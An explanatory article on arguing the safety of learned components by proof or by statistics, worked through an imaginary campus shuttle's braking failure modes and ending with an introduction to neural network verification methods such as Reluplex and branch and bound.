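# Proof and statistics in safety arguments for machine-learning components, and how to combine them by failure mode

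## In what two ways can a learned component be argued safe?

A safety argument is the reasoning and evidence engineers use to justify putting a machine into service where it could hurt someone. Many such machines now contain a learned component, a part (usually a neural network) whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers can argue that such a component is safe either by proving mathematically that a given failure never happens or by using statistics to show that it happens rarely enough. Most components need both methods, because they can fail in several ways and neither method suits all of them.

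An imaginary driverless shuttle carries passengers around a campus at little more than walking pace. A neural network reads the shuttle's camera and sends commands to the brakes. Each encounter with an obstacle is a *demand*, an occasion when the component must act correctly. The designers set a target for each of the three kinds of failure that concern them.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Highest acceptable probability per demand |
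|---|---|---|
| M1 | The component sends a braking command outside the permitted range | 10⁻⁵ |
| M2 | The component misses the obstacle | 10⁻³ |
| M3 | Small, bounded sensor noise changes the component's decision | 10⁻³ |

If the shuttle meets 100 obstacles a day, the target for M1 allows one bad command in nearly three years, while the target for M2 allows one missed obstacle every ten days. That miss rate would be alarming on a motorway, and even at walking pace it is tolerable only if something else, such as an attendant with a stop button, catches most of the misses.

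*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for a learned pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking in a simulated car. It identifies two hazards, missed pedestrians and "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for no good reason and the driver can do nothing about it. The shuttle has no ghost-braking failure mode because its failures are counted per demand, and a false alarm on an empty path falls outside every demand. An engineer who wanted to limit false alarms would have to count them per hour or per kilometre instead.

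How strict a target seems also depends on what it counts. Borg and colleagues allow their detector to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, which seems lax beside 10⁻³. But the camera takes many images during an encounter, and missing a pedestrian in one of them need not delay braking. They therefore also require that, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector miss each pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. The extra images help less if misses cluster, which they may well do, since a pedestrian who is hard to see in one image is probably hard to see in the next.

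### Faults, failures and specifications

In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues proposed standard terms in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A *failure* is an event in which a system departs from correct service. A *fault* is the cause, and it can lie dormant for years. *Failure modes* are the different forms the departure can take. For the shuttle's component, "missed obstacle" is a failure mode. If the shuttle fails to brake for a pushchair, that event is a failure, and whatever in the network made it insensitive to pushchairs is the fault.

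Errors in a trained network can't be traced to a wrong line of code, as faults in ordinary software often can. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes them to gaps in the training data, mislabelled images and the tendency of training to favour common cases over rare ones. Accidental correlations also cause errors. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

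A *specification* is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. For M1, it says that the command must lie between zero and the hardest braking the designers permit. For M3, it says that the decision with noise must equal the decision without it. M3 therefore differs from M2, because a component that misses the same pushchair with and without noise is consistent but still wrong. As for M2, conventional components come with a written specification, but the National Academies observe that learned components have training examples instead, and no set of examples covers every possible input.

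Avižienis and colleagues say a system fails if it departs from its specification, or if it follows a specification that does not adequately describe what the system is for. A proof can rule out only the first kind of failure.

The *operating distribution* is the probability of each input in real use, such as how often the shuttle meets a child, a crate or a cyclist in the rain. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the older software-testing term "operational profile" and stress that reliability depends on the user's behaviour as well as on the software. The same network can have different failure probabilities on a quiet campus and outside a school.

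Engineers collect their claims in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets its safety claims. It is also called a safety case when its subject is safety. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers build one. The top claim, such as "the system is adequately safe", is too vague to support directly with evidence, so they repeatedly split it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test or prove. For the shuttle, the claim about the braking component splits into one claim for each failure mode.

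### The two claims in symbols

Let x stand for everything the component receives during one encounter, including any sensor noise, and f(x) for what it does in response. Let X be a stated set of such inputs, and S(x) the outputs that the specification allows for x. The *correctness claim* for a failure mode is then

f(x) ∈ S(x) for every x in X.

For the *rareness claim*, let D be the operating distribution, so that D(x) is the probability that a demand brings the input x. The claim is

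P(f(x) ∉ S(x)) ≤ p when x is drawn from D, with confidence c.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes the probability on the left as the sum of D(x) over all inputs x on which the component is wrong.

Of the two claims, only the rareness claim depends on how often each kind of obstacle appears. Suppose the campus has only three kinds of obstacle: pedestrians make up 90% of encounters, cyclists 9.95% and fallen branches 0.05%. The component brakes for every pedestrian and every cyclist, but never for a branch. Its probability of missing an obstacle is 0.0005, half the target for M2, so the rareness claim is true. After a storm, branches make up 5% of encounters for a week. The probability of a miss rises to 0.05, fifty times the target, although the network is unchanged.

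The correctness claim was false both before and after the storm. If the component had braked for all three kinds of obstacle, the claim would have been true in both weeks, and the failure probability would have been zero under any mixture of the three. The correctness claim does not involve D, so nobody has to estimate D to argue for it.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) seeks a guarantee that covers every encounter between aircraft, because simulations can only sample a finite number of them. The guarantee holds for aircraft that manoeuvre within assumed limits. When Julian and Kochenderfer loosened those limits, potentially unsafe encounters appeared.

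An engineer can support the rareness claim without a proof, without looking inside the component, and without knowing which inputs make it fail. However, the claim doesn't establish whether the component will fail on any particular input. It also needs a confidence level, c, because the engineer computes the limit p from a sample of demands, which may be unrepresentative. Confidence of 95% means that the method of calculation gives a true upper limit in at least 95% of the cases where someone uses it.

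*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a component that detects stop signs. The probability that it misses a sign without warning that it may be wrong must be below 0.002, at a confidence of 99.99%. A miss with a warning does not count towards this probability, because the rest of the vehicle can still react.

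### Uncertainty in the world and uncertainty about it

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use a coin to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. This is aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world, and study cannot remove it. Someone who does not know whether the coin is fair also has epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world, which they can reduce by tossing the coin many times.

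A rareness claim involves both kinds of uncertainty. M2's failure probability is like the coin's bias in that it describes how often failures happen. An engineer who knew it exactly still could not say whether M2 will miss the next pushchair. Not knowing its true value is uncertainty about the world, which testing reduces.

With a correctness claim, all the uncertainty is about whether the proof is right and its specification matches what the designers meant. If both are correct, M1 cannot occur on any input in X. If either is wrong, M1 may occur, at a rate that nobody has measured. An assessor can express this uncertainty as the *proof doubt*, the assessor's probability that a failure mode can occur in service despite a proof that it cannot.

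Proof doubt and failure probability are easy to confuse because both are probabilities and may even have the same value. Suppose the assessor's proof doubt for M1 and the failure probability per demand for M2 are both one in a thousand. Over the next 100,000 demands, the shuttle will miss about 100 obstacles. It will almost certainly send no forbidden commands, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the component is capable of sending them, in which case it could send anywhere from none to thousands. So a proof doubt of 10⁻³ does not by itself break M1's target of 10⁻⁵ per demand. To compare the two, the assessor must also judge how often the component would fail if the proof were wrong.

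Littlewood and Rushby concede that the distinction between uncertainty in the world and uncertainty about the world is less sharp than the coin example suggests. They treat the chance that a program is imperfect as uncertainty "in the world" by imagining the program as a random pick from all those that the same problem and development process might have produced. This is useful for theory, but an assessor has only one finished network to judge, so the doubt about whether it is imperfect is uncertainty about the world.

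Their interest came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was entirely correct, so the requirement was a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per demand. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that engineers might have claimed it had no design faults. At Sizewell the two claims would have applied to separate systems, whereas in the shuttle both concern a single network.

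### From hunting faults to measuring failures

Engineers have long set failure rates for hardware because parts break at measurable rates. Software does not wear out. If a program fails on an input in a given state, it will fail every time those conditions recur until someone changes the program. Kläs and colleagues explain that this is why safety standards set target failure probabilities for a safety function as a whole but not for the software in it. An interviewee in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) recalls that another obstacle to measuring software failures was that contractors said their software did not fail.

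Aviation went furthest in the other direction. Its software guidelines, as Pai describes them, deliberately avoid failure probabilities and prescribe more rigorous development when the possible consequences are worse. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) report that DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, sets 71 objectives for the most critical level and 69, 62 and 26 for the levels below. Nobody expects this work to find faults, and Rushby and colleagues point out that finding them would cast serious doubt on how the developers had built the software. The work provides confidence that there are no faults, from which the assessor infers that failures will be very improbable. Aviation needs this indirect argument because a catastrophic failure of an airliner must occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, a rate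 far too low for testing alone to confirm.

The detour works only if engineers understand the design, and they mostly do not understand learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, note that developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment and cannot understand in detail how it works. They doubt that such a component can be assured on its own. The National Academies state that perception systems built by machine learning will never be perfect. For a failure mode like M2, then, some faults will remain. Kläs and colleagues conclude that engineers should estimate how often these faults will become active and argue from that estimate.

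Pai expects aviation regulators to require something similar, and gives an example close to the shuttle. A learned component warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "No Entry" sign. Losing the warning without the crew noticing is a minor hazard, with an allowance of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Analysis of the whole system leaves an allowance of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for signs the component fails to detect. An average flight meets two signs, so the allowance per sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

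Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to this change because software failures are systematic, not random. She argues that treating them like hardware breakdowns is technically infeasible and distracts from the design flaws that cause them. The charge of infeasibility seems too strong for a component like the shuttle's. A trained network that no longer changes is deterministic, as Pai stresses, but which input it receives next depends on the world, so its failure probability has a definite meaning once someone has fixed the operating distribution. The charge is much stronger for general-purpose models because, as Khlaaf notes, nobody has defined their conditions of use.

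Her other point also applies to the shuttle. A miss rate of 10⁻³ could mean that the component misses one obstacle in a thousand with no pattern, or that it misses every wheelchair user, if wheelchair users make up one encounter in a thousand. The National Academies make the related complaint that current learned components rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events. An engineer who suspects such a pattern can treat missed wheelchair users as a separate failure mode with its own target.

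## Which failure modes suit proof, and which suit statistics?

Before choosing between proof and statistics, engineers need to know which failure modes matter and how rare each must be. They learn this through *hazard analysis*, in which they list the ways the whole vehicle could hurt someone, decide how often they can tolerate each, and trace each hazard to the parts that could cause it.

Engineers can do this tracing in either direction. In *failure mode and effects analysis*, an engineer takes one part, lists the ways it can fail and follows the effects of each upwards. A *fault tree* works downwards from a hazard, splitting it into causes joined by OR, where any one is enough, or by AND, where all must occur together. At an OR, the sum of the causes' probabilities is an upper limit on the probability of the resulting event. At an AND, the probabilities multiply if the causes are independent.

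### From hazards to targets

The shuttle's braking component can contribute to two hazards. The shuttle can hit an obstacle, or it can brake so hard that standing passengers fall.

Suppose the operator accepts about one walking-pace collision a year. At 100 obstacles a day, that is roughly 3 × 10⁻⁵ per demand. A collision happens if the brakes themselves fail or if nothing tells them to act. The engineers set aside 10⁻⁵ for the brakes, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁵. For nothing to tell the brakes to act, the component must fail to command braking and the attendant must fail to press the stop button. If the attendant overlooks one such obstacle in a hundred, the component may fail on 2 × 10⁻³ of demands, and the engineers split this equally between M2 (missed obstacles) and M3 (decisions changed by noise):

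10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × (10⁻³ + 10⁻³) = 3 × 10⁻⁵.

A miss caused by noise counts under both M2 and M3, so the sum errs on the safe side.

The attendant can't protect passengers from violent braking, because they fall before anyone can react. M1 (commands outside the permitted range) therefore gets no allowance for the attendant. If the operator accepts one such command in about three years, the target for M1 is 10⁻⁵.

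The weakest number here is the one in a hundred obstacles that the attendant is assumed to overlook. It has to hold for the obstacles the component misses, and a person in dark clothes at dusk is hard for both the camera and the attendant to see. If the attendant overlooks one in ten of those obstacles, M2 and M3 must each be ten times rarer.

Pai takes the calculation down to single images, for the component that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs. It may miss 2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs. It receives 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it fails when the network misses seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is

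Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This equals the allowance when q is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that misses one image in ten can thus be good enough for a component that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, and assumes independence only to set the requirement, not to check it. A network could miss one sign in ten in all 12 images and detect every other sign in every image. It would meet the requirement for images, but the component would miss 500 times as many signs as allowed. Testers would catch this only by counting missed signs as well as missed images, and Pai's requirements cover both.

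A list of failures can also leave out hazards in which the component makes no error. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a lane-keeping component whose training data included no temporary or removed lane markings. On a road with old markings, the component accurately measures the car's distance to the wrong line, and the car leaves its lane. The paper recommends looking for such cases alongside the usual failure modes. However, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reports that makers of products with learned components rarely adopt even established methods such as failure mode and effects analysis.

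### Five questions for each failure mode

Once a failure mode has a target, the choice between proof and statistics comes down to five questions.

| Question | M1: command out of range | M2: missed obstacle | M3: noise changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can engineers write the forbidden behaviour as a condition on inputs and outputs? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can they describe the relevant inputs as a set? | Yes, all possible images | No | Only around each recorded image |
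| Is the network within a verifier's reach? | If it is small enough | There is nothing to verify | If it is small enough, one image at a time |
| Is there a reliable way to judge each test? | Yes, compare the command with the limits | Only people's labels, which contain errors | Yes, compare two decisions |
| Is the target within reach of testing? | Barely: about 300,000 demands | Yes: about 3,000 demands | Yes: about 3,000 demands |
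| Best support | Proof | Statistics | Proof for single images, statistics for how common such images are |

The first two questions matter because a verifier, a program that searches for proofs about networks, can only accept problems stated in a certain form. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains, an engineer gives the verifier a condition P on the network's inputs and a condition Q on its outputs. The verifier then tries to find an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, or to show that there is none.

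One example is ACAS Xu, a benchmark network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. It receives five measurements, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the system wrote nine properties for it. One is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". This property is easy to write down because "straight ahead" and "approaching" are ranges of the numbers the network receives.

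M1 is easier still. P can simply require that every pixel has a legal brightness, which covers every image the camera could produce and a vast number it never will. Q requires a command between zero and the permitted maximum. The extra images do no harm if the proof succeeds, but if the verifier finds a violation on an image that looks like television static, the engineers have to work out whether the camera could ever produce it.

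Even when a property is precisely defined, proving that a network satisfies it can take too much computation. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, which in practice means that the computation needed can increase sharply as networks grow. ACAS Xu has five inputs, while a network that processes camera images can have thousands or millions. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), a study by the European aviation safety agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concluded that the tools needed more work before they could handle models with many inputs.

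Statistics require neither P nor Q, but someone must decide whether the component passed each test. In the stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues, a test on 100,000 images supports the target of 0.002 if the component misses fewer than 149 signs. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the limit falls to 64, because Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a miss.

M2's target is 10⁻³, so wrong labels at that rate would use up the whole allowance. The shuttle's engineers could avoid the problem by placing crates and dummies in the road themselves, since they would then know what was there. But staged encounters don't follow the operating distribution, so the test would be less representative even though its labels were better.

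The numbers of demands in the table are for 95% confidence and assume no failures during testing. At 100 obstacles a day, the shuttle needs a month to meet 3,000 of them and more than eight years to meet 300,000. Recorded images would speed up a test of M1, because a computer can check each command, but the engineers would still need 300,000 encounters representative of real use, which a proof of M1 makes unnecessary.

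Some failure modes suit neither method. If the shuttle drove on a motorway and the target for M2 were 10⁻⁷, nobody could write the specification for a proof, and a direct test would need about 30 million encounters without a miss. The engineers would then have to look for other evidence or change the vehicle to loosen the component's target, for instance by adding a second sensor.

Splitting a failure mode by cause can also help, because engineers can then use proof for the part that allows it. M3 could have stayed inside M2, since noise that hides a pedestrian causes a missed obstacle. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) analyses a pedestrian detector and lists missed pedestrians twice, because they have two causes with different remedies. If the network is too sensitive to small changes, developers can train it on disturbed images and certify its tolerance.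 If it generalises badly, they need more balanced training data and a comparison with other sensors. Pai similarly suggests dividing a network's failure probability into a part for each cause.

### Why "there is a pedestrian in this image" resists specification

The specifications for M1 and M3 mention nothing outside the network. For M3, with a recorded image x and noise of size at most ε, the condition is

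decision(x′) = decision(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖x′ − x‖ measures how far the noisy image x′ is from x.

*Monotonicity*, the requirement that an output move in only one direction as an input grows, also concerns only the network. An engineer might require, for example, that a nearer obstacle never lead to weaker braking. This requirement suits a network that receives the distance as a number, not one that receives only pixels. Checking it involves comparing two runs of the network, which was awkward until recently because the first version of VNN-LIB, the language most engineers use to write queries for verifiers, allowed for only one run of one network. Engineers had to merge copies of the network into a single file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a version in which one query can refer to the same network several times.

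M2, by contrast, is defined by comparing the component's output with what is actually in the road. To prove that M2 never occurs, an engineer would have to state which arrays of pixel values show an obstacle. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call a pedestrian an "emergent phenomenon" relative to an image made of pixels, because the concept belongs to a different level of description. Smith and colleagues, following Salay and Czarnecki, write that if someone could write a specification for such a task, it might not need machine learning.

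Even in words, a requirement such as Burton's example, "detect a pedestrian in the road", is hard to state precisely. Somebody must decide whether a child on a scooter or a person lying on the ground counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden a pedestrian may be, and how many misses in a row are acceptable. Engineers can eventually settle these questions in English, but they cannot translate the answers into pixel values.

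Cordeiro and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the difference between the real-world concepts in which people state requirements and the lists of numbers that a network processes. They break a proof about a whole system into three steps. The first shows that the network has some mathematical property, the second that a network with this property gives the right answers about real things, and the third that a system with such a component is safe. The second step is fairly short for ACAS Xu, because each input is a physical measurement, but nobody knows how to write it for M2.

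The gap affects M3 as well. A verifier can prove that no noise up to size ε changes the decision on one recorded image, which makes that image a *certified input*. To rule out M3, it would have to prove this for every image the shuttle will ever receive, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in operation. Proofs therefore usually cover small regions around recorded images instead, and statistics are needed to estimate how often a new image will also be certifiable.

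Testing does not require a formal definition of a pedestrian, because a person can recognise one without defining it. Burton therefore first writes the safety requirement as a claim that the component is correct and then, since nobody can prove that, claims instead that it rarely fails. The probability of failure covers only demands that meet stated assumptions, such as daylight and dry roads, so engineers need a separate argument that the shuttle will not drive in the dark.

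### Attempts to narrow the gap

Some researchers try to specify perception in terms closer to human concepts. With *RBT4DNN* (2025), developers write requirements using a glossary of visible features, such as "has feathers" or "has wings", each either present in an image or absent. For the shuttle, a requirement might be that the component brakes whenever the image contains wheels and a seated person. Such a requirement is precise, but a person or a program must still decide whether an image contains wheels. *RBT4DNN* uses the requirements to guide testing, where this need is less of an obstacle than in a proof.

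*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) specifies requirements with reference images instead of words. An engineer supplies an image, say of a fire, and a pretrained network converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. The engineer can then require the system always to avoid states that resemble the image. The pretrained network determines what counts as resemblance, so a proof would be only as good as the network's measure of what looks like a fire.

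Others leave the perception network unspecified and verify the system around it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) distinguishes three approaches. Engineers can model the camera mathematically and verify it together with the network. They can assume a contract that limits the network's errors and prove that the system is safe while the errors stay within that limit, but this tells them nothing about the risk when the errors exceed it. Or they can replace the network with a table of how often it makes each kind of error and calculate the probability that the whole system fails. The third approach builds statistics into the specification, and it needs separate statistics for different conditions because error rates can vary widely. One network for steering an aircraft along a taxiway estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in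 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

A formal specification can lead to a rareness claim instead of a correctness claim. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes software that turns requirements in restricted English into logical formulas that can include probabilities. When its developers applied it to an industrial perception system with learned components, all but two of the requirements were probabilistic. Checking that the formulas meant what the engineers intended took about 30 hours of discussion over several months. The effort is worthwhile even for a mode like M2, because a precise rareness claim defines what testers should count.

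### As rare as practicable, and rare enough

A numerical target can be too easy to meet as well as too hard. Kläs and colleagues imagine a warning against a risk so small that people used to accept it without one. Even a warning that often fails to sound is better than none, so its target can be very loose. A developer who only had to meet that target could stop while easy improvements remained.

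Kläs's group at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany proposes two claims for every critical failure mode. Developers must show that they have reduced the failure probability as far as reasonably practicable and that it meets a numerical target. Adler and Klaes (2022) present the proposal in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, as part of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI.

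A component may still be too dangerous after its developers have done everything practicable. According to Adler and Klaes, models for common classification tasks generally misclassify between one case in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. The strictest level in IEC 61508, a basic safety standard for electronic systems, allows a failure probability of only 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand.

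Adler and Klaes also set two conditions that come before either claim. Developers should use a learned component only where conventional software could hardly do the job, and they should limit the consequences of its failures. For M1, a few lines of ordinary code could clip every command to the permitted range, and those lines would be much easier to prove correct than a network. No such simple check exists for M2, which is why the system has a learned component, so engineers must rely on the attendant to limit the consequences.

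The evidence for "as far as reasonably practicable" comes from how the developers specified, built and analysed the component, and how they operate it. For M2, it might include records showing that they added images of wheelchairs and pushchairs to the training data, tried several kinds of network, and stopped when further work brought too little improvement to justify its cost. This evidence does not establish how often the component misses an obstacle.

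The numerical claim needs a justified target and a test on representative data that the developers did not use to build the component. It also needs estimates of whatever could make the test misleading. Kläs and colleagues count every demand outside the intended conditions as a failure, because nobody can collect a representative sample of such demands. Suppose one in 5,000 of the shuttle's encounters falls outside those conditions, and one test label in 5,000 is wrong. Each takes 2 × 10⁻⁴ from M2's allowance of 10⁻³, so the tests must show a miss rate below about 6 × 10⁻⁴. A mechanism that flags doubtful decisions can recover some of that allowance, if the developers have measured how many misses it catches and the vehicle reacts safely to the flag.

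A proof can support both claims. If M1 cannot occur, its probability is below any target and cannot be reduced further, although doubt about the proof remains.

Adler and Klaes discussed the proposal with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. One problem was the lack of objective criteria for accepting such an argument, so two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same case. Auditors seem more likely to disagree about the practicability claim than about the numerical one, because they can recalculate a confidence bound but have no formula for when another month of collecting images stops being reasonable. Judging that takes experience in both safety engineering and data science, and Adler and Klaes report that people with a strong background in both are extremely rare.

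## How is a neural network proved never to fail in a given way?

Of the shuttle's failure modes, M1, a braking command outside the permitted range, is the best candidate for proof. Testing could never rule it out for every possible image because there are too many, so a proof has to cover them all at once. Even a 10-by-10-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels per pixel can take 256¹⁰⁰ forms, a number with 241 digits.

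Engineers use a verifier, which either proves that every network input satisfying condition P gives an output satisfying condition Q, produces a counterexample, or runs out of time. Nobody writes such a proof by hand because, according to slides from the Topos Institute (2025), neural networks are massive and their parts have no meaning that a person could reason about separately.

### Why the cases multiply

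A network computes in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and passes the sum z through a simple function. The usual choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is called active when z is positive and inactive otherwise.

Without ReLUs, the whole network would be a single linear formula. A verifier could find its largest output by setting each input to whichever end of its range raises the output. This doesn't work with ReLUs, because changing an input can switch some of them on and others off, which changes the formula.

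A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. If x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, y is the braking command and 1.5 is the hardest braking permitted, this is the upper bound in M1's specification. The lower bound, that the command is never negative, follows immediately because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

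Each ReLU is either active or inactive, which makes four cases.

| Active ReLUs | Where this happens | Output y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| Only h₁ | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Only h₂ | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Neither | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 1, and therefore never exceeds 1.5. Each case is easy to check because the network is linear within it, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU. A network with 300 ReLUs, which is tiny by today's standards, can have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

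Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed why no shortcut is likely to work on every network. They turned a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes every clause in a list true, where a clause looks like "A or B or C". Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c),

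which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. ("Not A" is simply 1 − a.) Adding up the results for n clauses gives n only if every clause is true. A verifier that can decide whether the output ever reaches n has therefore solved 3-SAT. If it were guaranteed to finish in polynomial time on every network, it would do so on every 3-SAT problem too, and nobody has found a method that does.

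This is a statement about the worst case. Networks that engineers want to verify are often much easier.

### Exact methods

An exact method gives the right answer if it has enough time. The first kind treats verification as constraint solving. The verifier writes the network as a list of equations, adds the condition that the output violates the property, and looks for values that satisfy all of these constraints. If there are none, the property holds.

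Katz and colleagues' method, Reluplex, postpones deciding whether each ReLU is active. It gives every ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't match the ReLU function. Their example is a tiny network whose output equals its input for inputs between 0 and 1. The question is whether an input in that range can give an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. One ReLU must then output 0.5 although its input is still 0. Reluplex repairs this by raising the ReLU's input to 0.5, which in turn forces the network's input to 0.5. All the values are now consistent, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting into cases.

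Repairs can repeat without making progress, so after five repairs to the same ReLU, Reluplex splits on it, considering first one state and then the other. As it runs, it also updates limits on every value, and these often settle the state of other ReLUs. Katz and colleagues frequently found that once Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest were settled. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the approach to convolutional networks, which are commonly used to process images.

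A second exact method, mixed-integer programming, gives each ReLU a switch s that must be 0 or 1. If the value z going into a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, as it does for both ReLUs in the small network, four inequalities describe the output h exactly:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ s, h ≤ z + 1 − s.

With s = 1 they force h to equal z, and with s = 0 they force h to equal 0. General-purpose optimisation software can then search for the largest y. It still has to try different switch settings, and the number of switches grows with the network.

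### Bound propagation

Bound propagation is faster than exact verification but inexact. The verifier takes a whole range of inputs at once and calculates limits on every unit's value, layer by layer.

The simplest version uses intervals. In the small network, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Likewise, x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Adding the intervals for h₁ and h₂ gives a range of 0 to 2 for y. This range is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5.

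The bounds are loose because the intervals don't track how h₁ and h₂ both depend on x₂. h₁ can reach 1 only when x₂ is 0, and h₂ can reach 1 only when x₂ is 1, so they can't both reach 1 at once, but the intervals allow it. In a deep network, this error feeds into the next layer and grows, so the final interval may be too wide to be useful.

### Branch and bound

The remedy is to split the problem into pieces and calculate new bounds for each. For the small network, one split at x₂ = 0.5 is enough.

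- If x₂ is between 0 and 0.5, then x₁ − x₂ is at most 1 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 0.5. So y is at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.
- If x₂ is between 0.5 and 1, then x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.5 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 1. So y is at most 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

Every input falls in one half or the other, so y never exceeds 1.5, and the proof is complete.

A stricter limit would need more strips. Dividing the range of x₂ into n equal strips gives an upper bound of 1 + 1/n, so proving that y never exceeds 1.1 takes ten strips. The bound stays above 1, the true maximum, however many strips the verifier uses. A verifier that splits on the state of the ReLUs proves a bound of exactly 1 with four pieces, the four cases in the table.

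The general procedure is *branch and bound*. The verifier calculates a bound and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits the problem and repeats the process on each piece, discarding pieces as soon as it has proved them. It usually searches for counterexamples at the same time, since a single one disproves the property. Verifiers usually split on the inputs when a network has few of them and on ReLUs when it has many, because halving the range of each of 1,000 pixels just once would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

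Better bounds mean fewer splits. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. (Adding the last two inequalities of the mixed-integer version gives the same line.) For the small network this means

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2.

In the sum, x₂ cancels, leaving y ≤ x₁ + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. This proves the claim without any split, because the lines keep the information about x₂ that the intervals lost. The leading verifiers use lines like these, adjust their slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible, and compute them for thousands of pieces at once on graphics processors. Other verifiers use *zonotopes*, shapes that record how several values vary together.

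For M1, engineers can also design the network to make the proof easy. Suppose the permitted commands run from 0 to B, and the network's last step turns its raw result z into

y = B − ReLU(B − ReLU(z)).

The inner ReLU is at least 0, so subtracting it from B gives at most B. The outer ReLU is therefore between 0 and B, and so is y. Interval arithmetic proves this for any z, so the verifier doesn't have to analyze the millions of calculations before the last step. The network is clipping its own output, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do. This guarantees only that the output stays in range, so a component that always commanded full braking would pass.

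### The aircraft networks

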